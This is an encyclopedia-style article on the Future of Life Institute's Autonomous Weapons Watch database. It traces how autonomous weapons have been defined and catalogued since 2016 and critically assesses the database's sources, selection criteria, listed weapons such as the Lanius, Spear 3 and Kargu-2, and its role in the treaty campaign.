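# Autonomous Weapons Watch, the Future of Life Institute's public database of weapons

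## Autonomous weapons and the catalogues made before 2024

Autonomous Weapons Watch is a free online database of weapons that can do some of their work without a human operator, according to their makers or other public evidence. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit organisation that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, had it online by July 2024. Researchers and campaigners had by then been compiling similar lists for eight years. They repeatedly had difficulty because people disagree about which weapons are autonomous, and because the technical facts that would settle the question for a particular weapon are often not public.

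### What makes a weapon autonomous

A US Department of Defense directive, issued in 2012 and updated in 2023, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". To engage a target is to use force against it. A weapon that an operator can watch and override still counts if it can fire without the operator. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a paper on how soldiers and robots work together, calls this the most commonly cited definition, though no definition is universally accepted.

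The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines autonomous weapons by autonomy in their "critical functions", meaning selecting and attacking targets without human intervention. This is close to the American wording, and the ICRC explains both verbs. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) reprints a version in which selecting covers searching for or detecting a target, identifying it and tracking it, and attacking covers anything from interception to destruction.

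Heather Roff, then a research scientist at Arizona State University, found the American definition unclear about what "select" means. "Is it 'detect' or 'select'?" she asked in an interview for *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons* (Conn, 2016). The answer determines how many weapons the definition covers. Suppose a pilot chooses an aircraft and fires a homing missile at it, and the missile then detects and tracks the aircraft by itself. A great many ordinary guided missiles come close to being autonomous weapons if detecting and tracking count as selecting, as one could read the ICRC's gloss, but not if selecting means picking one object out of several candidates.

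One could also argue that the person who programs a weapon selects its targets, because somebody always decides in advance what sort of thing it will attack. Government experts meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, provisionally rejected that argument in their *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025). Their description can cover a weapon even if a human operator set the parameters of its targets. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) dates the group's final agreement on the elements of a definition to 4 September 2026. The agreed wording covers weapons that can pick out and attack a target by themselves "in a way that results in loss of life". In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) still find it far too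 broad, because many weapons built only to destroy equipment can also kill people, for instance when debris lands on an inhabited area.

The Harpy, a drone made by Israel Aerospace Industries, shows how much depends on the wording. It is a loitering munition, an explosive drone that waits over an area and then dives onto a target, in this case a radar. A crew launches it from a canister on a truck, and it flies to an area they have chosen, where it searches for radio signals on frequencies they specified before launch. It can stay in the air for nine hours. If it finds a match, it homes in on the signal and destroys the transmitter, and nobody has to approve the strike. Watts and Bode (2023) pieced together this account in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* from the company's marketing and press reports.

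The Harpy is an autonomous weapon system under the American and ICRC definitions, but not under the one the British Ministry of Defence published in 2017. The ministry reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". The Harpy checks radio signals against a list of frequencies and has no such understanding. This strict definition allowed the ministry to declare that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Lundgren and Wood suspect that the ministry chose the definition for this purpose. The ministry has since softened it.

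They are also dissatisfied with the broad definition. It includes landmines, missile interceptors and other weapons that armies have had for decades, and read literally, it would also cover a chatbot that picks out people online and sends them propaganda. They suggest keeping something like the American wording as a base and adding qualifiers to suit each purpose, such as whether the weapon is for use against people or equipment. This is sensible advice for anyone compiling a catalogue, because a list that records what each weapon can do remains useful to readers who define autonomous weapons differently.

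### Moving, finding and attacking

In their study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Boulanin and Verbruggen went further and argued that calling a whole weapon autonomous is imprecise and possibly meaningless. They preferred to ask which tasks the weapon performs alone. Each such task is an autonomous function, and it may have nothing to do with choosing targets.

Most autonomous functions concern movement. Drones take off and land by themselves, follow a vehicle or a soldier, or fly a route. The "autonomous navigation" in brochures usually means following coordinates that a person has entered. Ground vehicles navigate less autonomously than aircraft and boats because land is full of obstacles. Most ground vehicles in service in 2017 could navigate on their own only over terrain that someone had already mapped.

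Finding and tracking targets is a separate job, and the software for it dates from the 1970s. It compares sensor data with a target profile, the pattern that the weapon treats as a target. The pattern may be a shape and height for a tank, a sound for a submarine, or a speed for an incoming missile. The sentry guns in the SIPRI study could recognise a human being but could not tell a soldier from a civilian, and the software in general made many more false detections in bad weather or against a cluttered background. Popular Science's *Autonomous Weapons Are Already Here* quotes an example from Roff, the Buk missile system, which she connects with the shooting down of flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014. She said the Buk is good at finding aircraft in the sky but less good at telling a military transport from an airliner.

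Specialists describe the decision to attack by the operator's place in a "loop". With a human in the loop, the weapon may find and track a target, but a person must give the command to fire. With a human on the loop, the weapon can fire by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene. The American definition covers only the last two. Yet the sensors and recognition software may be identical in all three, and some weapons can switch between arrangements. Outsiders can often tell from a photograph or brochure that a drone can fly itself and recognise a vehicle, but it is much harder for them to learn whether it also fires without a person's command.

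### The catalogues of 2016 to 2023

Roff began her database because delegates to the UN talks typically mentioned the same two or three weapons, such as the Harpy and an American system for defending against rockets and mortar shells, and she was tired of hearing about them. She told an interviewer for HuffPost's *Experts Weigh In On Autonomous Weapons* that this made it seem there was nothing else to worry about. The ICRC had also asked for more data on weapons already in service. Working from public sources, she collected 284 systems by Conn's count, or "about 250" by her own in the same interview.

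Roff started with the five countries she counted as the largest arms exporters (Russia, China, the United States, France and Germany), then took their biggest manufacturers and included the weapons from those manufacturers that were in service. This excluded Israeli producers, including the maker of the Harpy. She marked each weapon as having or lacking about 20 capacities, such as navigation, homing, target identification and firing, and combined the results into three indices. "Self-mobility" measured whether a weapon could move by itself, "self-direction" whether it could identify targets, and "self-determination" whether it could set goals, plan and communicate. Most "smart" weapons scored high on the first two. Few if any had capacities of the third kind, although Roff saw a trend towards them, with better target identification and weapons that could change their plans after launch.

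The press put this more starkly. Rosenzweig (2016), in *AI on the Battlefield*, cited a summary by the news site Defense One, which said that the US military used AI more often to replace human operators than to help them, and that its smartest weapons worked "at the level of insects". The database itself recorded what weapons could do rather than how armies used them. It came out of a joint project between Roff and Article 36, a British group that works on limiting harm from weapons. Article 36's *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems and meaningful human control* (2016) names FLI as the project's funder, which links the database directly to Autonomous Weapons Watch. Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control" to mean enough human understanding of and influence over an attack for a person to judge it and answer for it.

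SIPRI's dataset followed in 2017 and was larger and more careful about its evidence. As of April that year it held 381 systems from twelve countries, this time including Israel. To qualify, a system needed an autonomous function in at least one of five areas: mobility, targeting, intelligence, working with other systems, and monitoring its own condition. The rule was so broad that fewer than half the entries were weapons. Boulanin and Verbruggen counted 175 armed systems, 195 unarmed ones and 11 they could not classify. They left out guided missiles and torpedoes because covering them would have required a separate study. Their sources were industry guides, company websites, newspapers, interviews, scientific articles and YouTube videos. They looked for three independent sources on each system but often could not find them, so the dataset uses a colour code to show how reliable the information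 is.

They found some autonomy in targeting in 154 systems. How these divide is the most useful result in the study:

| What the system does once it has found a target | Systems |
|---|---|
| Leaves the decision to fire to a human operator | 50 |
| Can attack without an operator's direct involvement | 49 |
| Helps an operator, but may or may not also attack by itself | 31 |
| Passes the information on (unarmed systems, and one of unknown status) | 24 |

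Most of the 49 were defensive weapons that protect ships, bases or vehicles from incoming projectiles. They worked under human supervision and fired by themselves only when there was no time for a person to react. Loitering munitions were the only offensive type identified in the study as able to find and attack targets alone. For another 31 systems, mostly air defence, two full-time researchers could not establish whether the weapon could select and attack targets without human intervention, which is the test in both the American and Red Cross definitions. Those 31 were nearly a quarter of the armed systems with autonomous targeting.

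By the end of 2021 campaigners were making their own lists. Kayser (2021), in *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems*, described ten systems for Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a treaty. His sources were company websites and media he trusted, many of them military. He picked examples for variety and to illustrate trends, so the list doesn't show how common such weapons are. He did not present all ten as autonomous weapons. The Agile Condor is a computer carried in a pod on an aircraft, and the Israeli Seagull is a boat that navigates by itself but is otherwise under remote control. He saw production spreading beyond the United States, Western Europe, Israel and South Korea to China, Russia, Turkey and Eastern Europe, and weapons becoming able to operate for longer, over larger areas and against more kinds of target.

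Kayser also noted that some companies use "autonomy" as a selling point in their brochures, while others, perhaps mindful of public opinion, stress that a human decides. The head of the firm behind the Drone 40, a small Australian munition, reportedly promised that it would never attack without human confirmation. Israel Aerospace Industries advertised its Mini Harpy both as a weapon whose operator approves each strike and as one with a "fully autonomous" option, and Kayser could only guess at what the option involved. Companies can exaggerate or play down what a weapon does on its own, and a compiler who relies on their brochures cannot easily tell which they have done.

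In April 2023 Watts and Bode, two academics in Britain and Denmark, published a catalogue of loitering munitions only. It covers a sample of 24 from around the world: three for use against radars, eight against armoured vehicles and thirteen against people. A munition did not have to attack by itself to be included. Their sources were manufacturers' marketing, defence ministries' publications, reputable news reports, earlier catalogues and social media. The main finding of the accompanying report, *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023), is that makers advertise most of these munitions as having a human in the loop. Most therefore, with the Harpy as the usual exception, do not fit neatly under the heading of autonomous weapons.

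Bode and Watts nevertheless argue that automation has already weakened human control, since an operator who approves a target the machine proposes may have control in name only. They may well be right, but they infer this from public descriptions and three case studies of recent wars, and their report, published with Article 36, ends by calling for a treaty.

They are franker about the limits of their material than anyone before them. They had neither used the weapons nor watched them being tested, and they ask readers to treat the entries as "indicative". Public accounts of "autonomy" were vague and sometimes contradicted one another. Even a reliable account of what a munition can do would not show what its users allow it to do, because armies do not publish their rules of engagement in enough detail, and a feature may exist without ever going into service. The evidence for some entries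 is thin. Relying on outside analysts, they write that the Chien Hsiang, a Taiwanese drone that resembles the Harpy, could "possibly" operate without a human in the loop. Even for the Harpy, the standard example of an autonomous weapon for a decade, it remains unclear whether any army has fielded it in an autonomous mode.

FLI funded the project behind Roff's database, and in late 2021 it published a short list of its own, *Real-Life Technologies that Prove Autonomous Weapons are Already Here*. The list describes the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that a UN report had linked to attacks in Libya; the Jaeger-C, an Australian robot vehicle; and the American MQ-9 Reaper. "Prove" is too strong for the Reaper, since the article reports a contract for software to fly it and recognise objects on the ground, and only predicts that the decision to strike might one day be automated too.

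## The 2024 launch: who made the database, how it works and what it first listed

FLI launched Autonomous Weapons Watch on 28 March 2024, in the first edition of its Autonomous Weapons Newsletter. Anna Hehir, who leads FLI's work on military AI, and Maggie Munro, an FLI communications strategist, write the newsletter. *Welcome back to The Autonomous Weapons Newsletter!* (Munro and Hehir, 2026) describes the newsletter's readers as mostly policymakers, journalists and diplomats. Hehir and Munro intended the database for the general public as well.

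In a short announcement, FLI said it would use "open source data" to follow autonomous weapons that were operating in conflict areas, that armed forces had bought, or that were still experimental. It would also publish reports on trends and post updates on X. The timing suited a campaign, because government experts had met under the CCW earlier that month and the same edition advertised two April conferences on autonomous weapons, in Freetown and Vienna.

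FLI's web pages are a poor guide to the launch date. The *Take Action* page on its campaign site calls the database "new" and mentions a newsletter that has "just launched", which fits March 2024. But on 28 November 2026, two years and eight months after the launch, FLI's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* page still called the database new and promised quarterly trend reports "soon".

### Who compiled it, and from what

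FLI presents the database as its own work, writing "We maintain a database" in *A Diplomat's Guide to Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a handbook it published in August 2024. It does not say in the handbook, the newsletter or its campaign pages who researches the entries, and it credits no partner.

The Omega Research Foundation would be an obvious partner. It studies the manufacture, trade and use of military and security equipment, and has spent 30 years collecting the publicly available material that open-source research on weapons depends on, such as brochures, trade-fair displays, official papers and press reports. Much of this material is easy to lose, because companies rewrite their websites and a brochure from a trade fair may never appear online.

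Omega Research Foundation's *Archive* describes a paper and electronic collection of companies' marketing material, including what they use at arms fairs, along with trade publications and lists of exhibitors. The foundation estimates that the material comes from more than 10,000 companies. A researcher could use such a collection to compare what a producer claimed about a weapon, including its autonomy, in one year and a few years later, though these would still be the company's own claims.

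Amnesty International, Drone Wars UK and the peace organisation Pax are among the groups that have used the archive, and lawyers have used material from it in court cases. Omega does not mention FLI or the database in this account. Neither organisation's description shows that Omega helped to build Autonomous Weapons Watch, or that any entry relies on Omega's files. Omega invites outside researchers to ask for access, so FLI could have used the archive without a formal partnership.

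FLI has given a few hints about its sources. When it publicised two new entries in April 2025, it credited one picture to the weapon's producer and the other to Defence Blog, a news site. In its guide, FLI calls the manufacture and sale of autonomous weapons "well-documented", citing a 2022 Defense One article about armed robots shown at a US Army convention. Such a display is good evidence that someone wants to sell a robot, but much weaker evidence that the robot can choose its own targets.

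Public sources are weaker still on what happens in war. The guide acknowledges that there are few independently verified accounts of autonomous weapons in recent conflicts. Munro and Hehir answered readers in April 2026 who asked how anyone could tell whether an army had used AI in an attack. They wrote that outsiders cannot fully know unless the army confirms it. Confirmation from the manufacturer would not be enough, because only the army knows how much autonomy it switched on. Observers can look for clues, such as an unusually large number of strikes or a drone that keeps attacking without a data link.

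This affects the three groups of weapons that FLI set out to track. A contract or press release can show that an army has bought a weapon or that a company is developing one. Battlefield wreckage or video can show that a weapon was there, but rarely shows whether a person approved the attack. An entry may therefore be correct in listing a weapon as "in operation" but give little information about its autonomy.

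### Choosing the "most concerning" weapons

FLI says the database covers the "most concerning" autonomous weapons. It does not explain in the newsletter, the guide or its campaign pages what makes one weapon more concerning than another, or how much autonomy a weapon needs for FLI to consider it.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) defines autonomous weapons in more than one way, so its definitions do not settle the second point. The guide says they "select and apply force to targets without human control", which is close to the American and Red Cross wording. *Slaughterbots are here*, the home page of FLI's campaign, says they use AI to "identify, select, and kill human targets". The Harpy, which attacks radars, would meet the first definition but not the second. FLI wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, are highly unpredictable or are not under meaningful human control.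 This position suggests a possible test for which weapons are of concern, but FLI has not said that it selects entries this way.

The lack of a rule matters more because FLI says that the database "reveals the scale of this technology today", whereas Kayser openly called his ten weapons "examples". FLI also calls the weapons in its database autonomous. Automated Decision Research, the monitoring team of Stop Killer Robots, also follows weapons that exist or that somebody has announced, but Stop Killer Robots' *Research and monitoring* page is more cautious. It describes them as weapons with features that might be informative about autonomy, which does not commit the team to calling any of them autonomous.

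A list of the most concerning weapons cannot show how many autonomous weapons exist or whether the number is growing. Suppose a hundred weapons in the world can attack without an operator, and an editor lists the twenty that worry her most. A year later, her list has thirty. Companies may have released ten new weapons, or the editor may have read more brochures and found ten old ones she had missed, or she may have begun to worry about weapons she had previously left off. A reader who saw only the list could not tell which had happened.

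The database may also misrepresent the share of autonomous weapons that are defensive. In the best count available in 2017, Boulanin and Verbruggen found that most systems able to attack without an operator were defensive. On its campaign home page, FLI gives automated missile defence as an example of military AI that does not raise the same concerns. If it left such systems out of the database for that reason, a reader would conclude that autonomous weapons are mainly for attack.

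A country's share of the entries would be just as hard to interpret. Companies that advertise autonomy are easier to find than those that don't, and an editor who reads English will find American and Israeli brochures more easily than Chinese ones. FLI has not described how it searches, so outsiders cannot correct for these biases.

The same caution applies to trends. In April 2025 FLI announced a batch of new entries and remarked on a trend towards missiles that seek out their own targets. The trend may well be real, but the batch could also include more of these missiles because FLI had started looking for them. To show a trend, FLI would have to apply a fixed rule to each year's weapons, or at least record when each weapon first appeared as well as when it was added to the database.

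The list can establish a minimum number of autonomous weapons. If twenty entries are correct, at least twenty such weapons exist, however many FLI has left out. This is enough to answer someone who thinks autonomous weapons are science fiction, which is one of FLI's uses for the database. But without a published rule for inclusion, readers have to check separately whether each entry is correct.

### The entries and the first weapons

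Each weapon that FLI publicised in April 2025 had its own page. By 30 July 2024, visitors could filter the list by type, category and tag. The evidence for the filters is a web address that FLI opened that day and listed among the references in its guide. In the address, the type is set to 3 and the category and tag are empty, but it does not show what type 3 is.

FLI cited this filtered list, along with a news article, to support its statement that Israel was developing, testing, producing and using autonomous weapons. The statement is awkward to check because readers have to work out which of the listed weapons FLI meant, and the list can change whenever FLI adds or removes an entry. A link to a particular weapon's page would have been better evidence.

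The guide describes the database as covering weapons and their manufacturers, and FLI took the six pictures on the guide's cover from it. An entry could therefore include at least a name, a producer and a picture. FLI gave no total number of entries in the launch announcement or in the guide. The six weapons on the cover are the earliest that can be placed in the database with confidence:

| Weapon | Producer | Country | Where it operates |
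|---|---|---|---|
| Altius 600 | Anduril | United States | Air |
| Lanius | Elbit Systems | Israel | Air |
| Seagull | Elbit Systems | Israel | Sea |
| Sharp Claw | Norinco | China | Land |
| UTAP-22 Mako | Kratos | United States | Air |
| Arion-SMET | Hanwha | South Korea | Land |

The six weapons on the cover were in the database by August 2024, though FLI may have added some of them after March. The database was itself a selection of weapons, and FLI picked these six from it for a cover, where variety and a good photograph count. Three of the six fly, but that is no reason to think that half the database did. The captions don't indicate which of the six were in use, which an army had bought and which were experimental.

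Inside the guide, FLI names five "known manufacturers" of autonomous weapons. Anduril, Norinco and Elbit are also on the cover. The other two are STM, the Turkish company behind the Kargu-2 drone on FLI's 2021 list, and Russia's Kalashnikov Group. A few pages later, FLI is less sure about Kalashnikov, writing that the company has "reportedly" been developing such weapons. Munro and Hehir made a clearer mistake in the launch edition of the newsletter, where they named STM as the producer of the Bayraktar TB2, a Turkish drone made by Baykar. They described the TB2 as non-autonomous, so it was presumably not in the database, but the error still matters because the database lists manufacturers.

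The Seagull is the oddest choice for the cover. If Kayser was right that a person controls everything except its navigation, the boat does not meet FLI's definition of an autonomous weapon, which is on the first page of the guide's text.

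## The 2025 additions and the evidence that listed weapons are autonomous

On 7 April 2025 FLI announced that it had added "a new series" of weapons to the database. Munro and Hehir showed pictures of two of them in the newsletter. One is the Spear 3, a cruise missile from the European company MBDA, together with Orchestrike, software that lets several missiles coordinate an attack. The other is a "football sized kamikaze drone", named in its page address as P.S. Killer. Munro and Hehir did not say how many other weapons were in the series or what the small drone does by itself.

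They also reported "a recent trend" towards autonomous missiles that can "seek and engage targets". They wrote that these missiles seem to fly too fast for a distant operator to stay in control.

### The missile trend

Two weapons, only one of them a missile, are too few to show a trend. The missile, Orchestrike, is also a poor example of a recent one. MBDA unveiled it at the Paris Air Show in 2023, nearly two years before FLI's announcement, and Aviation Week reports that the British government's defence laboratory contributed £3.5 million through a project that began in summer 2021. Dating weapons by when FLI listed them would therefore place Orchestrike several years too late.

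The newsletter's own news items are inconclusive. In November 2024 Munro and Hehir reported on the Bullfrog, an American anti-drone gun; the Bolt-M, Anduril's backpack-sized attack drone; and the Toutatis, a loitering munition from the French company Thales. None of these is a missile in the ordinary sense. FLI may have had several more missiles in mind in April 2025, but it did not name them in the announcement.

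The remark about speed also has problems. Homing missiles are not new, and a fast missile can still be under human control if a person chose its target before launch. According to Aviation Week, MBDA designed the Spear 3 so that the launching aircraft can give it a new task in flight.

FLI would have a better case if it focused on how fast the software selects targets. Greg Nunn, a spokesperson for MBDA, told Airforce Technology that the missiles can still switch targets about 20 seconds before they arrive. A pilot might have a working data link to several missiles and still have no time to judge what each was about to do.

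### Elbit's Lanius

The Lanius, which was in the database by August 2024, is a small quadcopter that carries an explosive and can fly inside buildings. Elbit Systems advertises in its 2022 brochure, *LANIUS*, that the drone can take off, navigate and scout "without user intervention". It can also find a way into a building, map the inside and identify which occupants are combatants, but an operator has to approve any attack. On its product page, the company calls the drone "highly autonomous" and lists "man-in-the-loop" engagement as an advantage.

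These claims are compatible, because the drone flies, searches and classifies people autonomously, while a person decides whether to attack. That person's control may still be limited. The drone can fly for only seven minutes, and the operator sees a stranger in a building whom the software may already have labelled a combatant. Elbit's brochure gives no error rate for these labels. An operator who cannot check the label has the kind of nominal control that worried Bode and Watts.

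Press coverage of the drone's launch adds little independent evidence. Lappin (2022), writing for the defence publisher Janes, took his specifications from Elbit and described the company's promotional video, in which one Lanius explodes behind a gunman who is firing from a window. Another lands and waits for someone to come through a closed door, then flies at them and explodes. A viewer cannot tell whether an operator approved either attack. Lappin also wrote that Elbit's control system, Legion-X, can run a group of unmanned vehicles "with minimal human oversight". That sounds like less control than the brochure describes, although the phrase may refer to steering the group rather than approving its attacks.

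### Spear 3 with Orchestrike

Orchestrike connects the missiles in a salvo to one another and to the aircraft that launched them. For example, if air defences shoot down the missile heading for the most important target, another can take over that target. AIN (2024), an aviation news service, reports that the weapons and the pilot do this together. ASDNews' *Orchestrike* (2024) reprints a press release in which MBDA promised that the missiles would "only ever operate within the boundaries of operator input". Airforce Technology went further and reported that a human operator "remains in the loop".

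The two descriptions are not equivalent. If a pilot marks four radars and launches eight missiles that only divide those radars among themselves, the pilot has chosen every target. If the pilot instead marks an area and the missiles attack any radar they find there, the software chooses the targets within boundaries the pilot set. MBDA's promise would be true in both cases, but "in the loop" would fairly describe the pilot only in the first. The public descriptions do not make clear which case applies.

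Evidence of how the software performs is also limited. SpaceWar reported that MBDA invited military visitors to the Farnborough air show in July 2024 to try a simulated raid that used the missile's real software and hardware. Janes (2024) reported at the time that MBDA was still trying to turn Orchestrike from a concept into a "realisable capability".

The Spear 3 is also years from service on its main aircraft. British pilots first flew an F-35B fighter carrying the missile in 2026, and Janes (2026) reports that Britain plans to field the two together in the early 2030s. Those flights showed that the jet could carry four missiles in one of its weapons bays, but they did not test how the missiles choose targets. FLI's stated scope includes experimental weapons, so the Spear 3 can belong in the database, but its entry describes what MBDA hopes the missile will do.

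### STM's Kargu-2

FLI has not confirmed that the database includes the Kargu-2, the Turkish drone on its 2021 list. In its guide for diplomats, FLI names the drone's producer, STM, but not the drone, and Munro and Hehir have not announced it as an entry in the newsletter. The Kargu-2 is still a useful comparison because it is the subject of the best-known claim that an autonomous weapon has attacked people in war.

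The claim comes from a UN panel of experts, which reported in March 2021 on fighting in Libya between forces allied with the Turkish-backed Government of National Accord and those of its rival, Khalifa Haftar. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), a legal analysis from the US military academy at West Point, quotes the central passage. The panel wrote that weapons such as the Kargu-2 could attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition", which it called "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability". It also wrote that retreating soldiers had been "hunted down and remotely engaged", a phrase Munro and Hehir quoted when they launched the database.

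The passage on data links describes how the weapons were programmed, but it does not establish that a Kargu-2 chose its own target in any particular attack. "Remotely engaged" would also be an odd way to describe an attack with no operator. The Lieber Institute treats the episode as a "possible use" of autonomous weapons and notes that the panel did not say for certain that the weapons had killed anyone.

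The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was less careful in 2021. In its article on "real-life technologies", it called the Libyan attack the first documented use of an autonomous weapon in a military operation, as far as it knew. It wrote that there were "no known humans 'in the loop'", which leaves open the possibility of an operator it didn't know about. FLI also drew on the recovery of a crashed Kargu-2, but wreckage can at best show what a drone was able to do, not which mode its users had chosen.

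STM's marketing does not make clear whether the Kargu picks its own targets. STM's brochure *KARGU* advertises "fully autonomous navigation" and a drone that can detect and strike still or moving targets. "Fully autonomous" describes the navigation, and STM does not say in that passage who picks the target. Army Recognition's *STM showcases rotary wing kamikaze drone Kargu at ADEX* (2022), a trade-press report from an arms fair in Baku, mentions "autonomous and manual modes", which could also refer mainly to flying.

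The Turkish defence site TurDef responded to the coverage by accusing Western media of an "anti-campaign" against the drone. It complained that the Red Cross had named both the Kargu-2 and the Israeli Harop munition, but the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* then mentioned only the Kargu-2. TurDef does not speak for STM, and its complaint about unequal treatment does not establish what operators did in Libya.

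Later footage is no more conclusive. Binnie (2024), in *Kargu loitering munition used in Azerbaijan exercise*, described a video that Azerbaijan's defence ministry released in June 2024. A soldier launches a Kargu with a handheld unit, and the video then implies that the Kargu destroyed a vehicle, but the munition is hard to see and the footage jumps. The video does not show who or what selected the vehicle.

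### Which definitions the three weapons meet

The American definition is based on what a weapon can do, so a weapon can qualify even if every army that owns it keeps an operator in charge. FLI's campaign definition is narrower because it covers only weapons that target people.

| Weapon | American definition | FLI's campaign definition |
|---|---|---|
| Lanius | No, if an operator must approve each attack, as Elbit states | No, for the same reason, although the drone can attack people |
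| Spear 3 with Orchestrike | Only if the software can choose targets that the operator has not chosen | Probably not, since MBDA markets it for use against air defences |
| Kargu-2 | Yes, if the UN panel described its programming correctly | Yes, on the same condition, if the user sets it to attack people |

None of the three weapons is clearly autonomous under the American definition, and the strongest candidate is the only one that FLI has not confirmed as an entry in the database. The Red Cross definition gives much the same results.

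FLI could also defend its choice of the Lanius by citing Munro and Hehir, who wrote in April 2026 that a human in the loop "does not mean there is meaningful human control". They said such control requires, among other things, an informed legal and moral assessment, predictable behaviour, and limits on the kinds of target and on the area and duration of an operation. An operator who hurriedly approves the software's choice might not meet these conditions. This is a good reason to worry about the Lanius, but FLI would need evidence of how soldiers operate the drone, which a sales brochure cannot provide.

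### Advertised capability and actual use

As Munro and Hehir accepted in the same issue of the newsletter, only the army that used a weapon can confirm how autonomously the weapon operated, so survivors and eyewitnesses are as uncertain as researchers. The clues that Munro and Hehir suggest are of limited help. They consider a swarm a strong sign of "autonomous navigation, targeting or engagement", but a person may still decide on every attack by drones that fly in formation by themselves. They also consider it "highly probable" that a drone without a stable data link or satellite navigation is both navigating and attacking alone. That is too confident about the attack, because an operator may have picked the target before the link failed.

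Official confirmation can also come late. In 2026, an investigation by the monitoring group Airwars and *The Independent* uncovered what Munro and Hehir call the first government confirmation that an AI-enabled attack had killed a civilian. The attack took place in Iraq in 2024. It may not have involved an autonomous weapon, since armies also use AI to suggest targets that people then attack.

An entry based on publicity can therefore support a statement such as "Elbit advertises a drone that classifies people by itself", but not "soldiers have let this drone choose whom to kill". Readers who take a listing as evidence of autonomous use will overestimate how often such use has happened. They may also underestimate a weapon's autonomy, since some producers may play down what it can do alone. An entry would be most useful if it separated the producer's claims, independent test results and confirmed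 uses, and dated each.

Although few uses have been confirmed, campaigners still need to know what companies are developing, because they want to stop unacceptable weapons before armies use them. In 2018 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic urged states to ban the development and production of fully autonomous weapons as well as their use. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) has the same preventive aim in its title. Regulators who waited for battlefield proof would act only after people had died, and might never get the proof.

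A brochure is useful evidence for this purpose, since it shows what a company wants to sell and thinks armies will buy. The reply is more convincing for a weapon like the Mini Harpy, whose maker advertised a "fully autonomous" option, than for the Lanius, because Elbit advertises an operator who approves each attack. The ICRC warns that users of autonomous weapons will probably not know "who or what will be struck, or when and where". An operator who approves a strike on a particular person in a particular room knows all of this, unless the drone has misidentified the person. To include the Lanius in a ban, regulators would have to argue that the approval is inadequate or that an army could easily remove it.

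### Updates after April 2025

Munro and Hehir published twelve issues of the newsletter between March 2024 and April 2026. After the launch, they announced new entries only once, in April 2025. They called the newsletter monthly until November 2024, but the next issue after May 2025 came ten months later. The April 2026 issue covered the use of AI in the war in Iran at length and did not mention the database.

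FLI may have added weapons without announcing them in the newsletter, as it had also promised updates on X. Several weapons in the newsletter look like obvious candidates for the database. One is the Russian S-71M, a drone that can reportedly find and attack moving targets "autonomously". Munro and Hehir wrote that it could seemingly do so with or without a human in the loop. They reported that the Bullfrog could also operate without human involvement, although its makers had equipped it to keep an operator in the loop. They did not say whether either weapon had a page in the database.

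None of the twelve issues carried a quarterly trend report either, although the Future of Life Institute was still promising them on its campaign page in late November 2026. Quarterly reports starting at the launch would have numbered about ten by then. The newsletter came closest in April 2025, with two sentences about missiles.

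## Use in the treaty campaign and reception, 2024 to November 2026

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) built the database for a campaign and presents it that way. Its campaign home page lists the database among resources "to support the push for regulation". Its page for would-be activists promotes it beside a general pledge, an Amnesty International petition and open letters from AI researchers and military veterans. FLI uses the database to show that autonomous weapons already exist, and the petitions and letters to show how many people object to them.

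### What FLI wants, and why some governments refuse

FLI wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people, behave very unpredictably or operate without meaningful human control. Other autonomous weapons would be allowed within limits on where and for how long they operate. A drone that recognises people and attacks them by itself would be illegal. A munition like the Harpy, which attacks radars, could stay legal if its users confined it to a small area for a short time and could predict what it would hit.

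The Future of Life Institute argues in its 2024 guide for diplomats that judges may struggle to hold anyone responsible when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people. It also warns of "flash wars", in which opposing systems react to each other and escalate a conflict before anyone can stop them. The weapons could be cheap enough for armed groups to use in targeted killings or genocide.

FLI lists ten states that opposed a treaty in 2024: Australia, Estonia, India, Israel, Japan, Poland, Russia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The main argument against a treaty, which FLI attributes to Israel and the United States, is that international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, is enough. It forbids attacks on civilians and indiscriminate attacks with any weapon, so it is already illegal to use an autonomous weapon among civilians if it cannot tell them from soldiers.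 On this argument, there is no reason to ban a weapon that can tell them apart. Israel also sees "operational advantages" in autonomous weapons.

The American position had changed little by November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report, reports that the United States largely prefers to let each state impose its own controls in line with humanitarian law. India has called a treaty premature and does not want to widen the "technology gap" between states.

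FLI replies that humanitarian law does not cover all its concerns, which include human rights, ethics and the spread of weapons to armed groups. It adds that as weapons get better at telling people apart, they also become better tools for genocide. Munro and Hehir's newsletter quoted a related remark to UN News by Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots. She said that the law applies "to people, not machines", so it is unclear who is accountable for an attack when no human is in the loop.

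Governments can answer that the commander who launched the weapon is a person and remains bound by the law. That answer works if she could foresee what the weapon would strike, but it is much less convincing for weapons whose targets she could not predict, which are the ones FLI most wants to ban.

A list of products cannot settle this disagreement, because both sides can accept every entry and still disagree about the law. The database is more relevant to India's objection that rules are premature, which is harder to defend when companies are already advertising the weapons.

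### The database in the 2024 guide

In the guide's frequently asked questions, FLI says that autonomous weapons already exist, quoting a 2024 *Nature* article that describes AI-guided autonomous weapons as "already in use". FLI concedes that their use is often hard to identify and refers readers to the database for an overview of the trade in them.

The database can support the answer that autonomous weapons are real, since one correct entry is enough. It does not show that armies are using them, and for that claim FLI relies on *Nature* and other reports. The answer will do little to persuade the states that oppose a treaty, because a government that sees operational advantages in autonomous weapons does not need convincing that they are real. It is more useful with the public or with a diplomat new to the subject.

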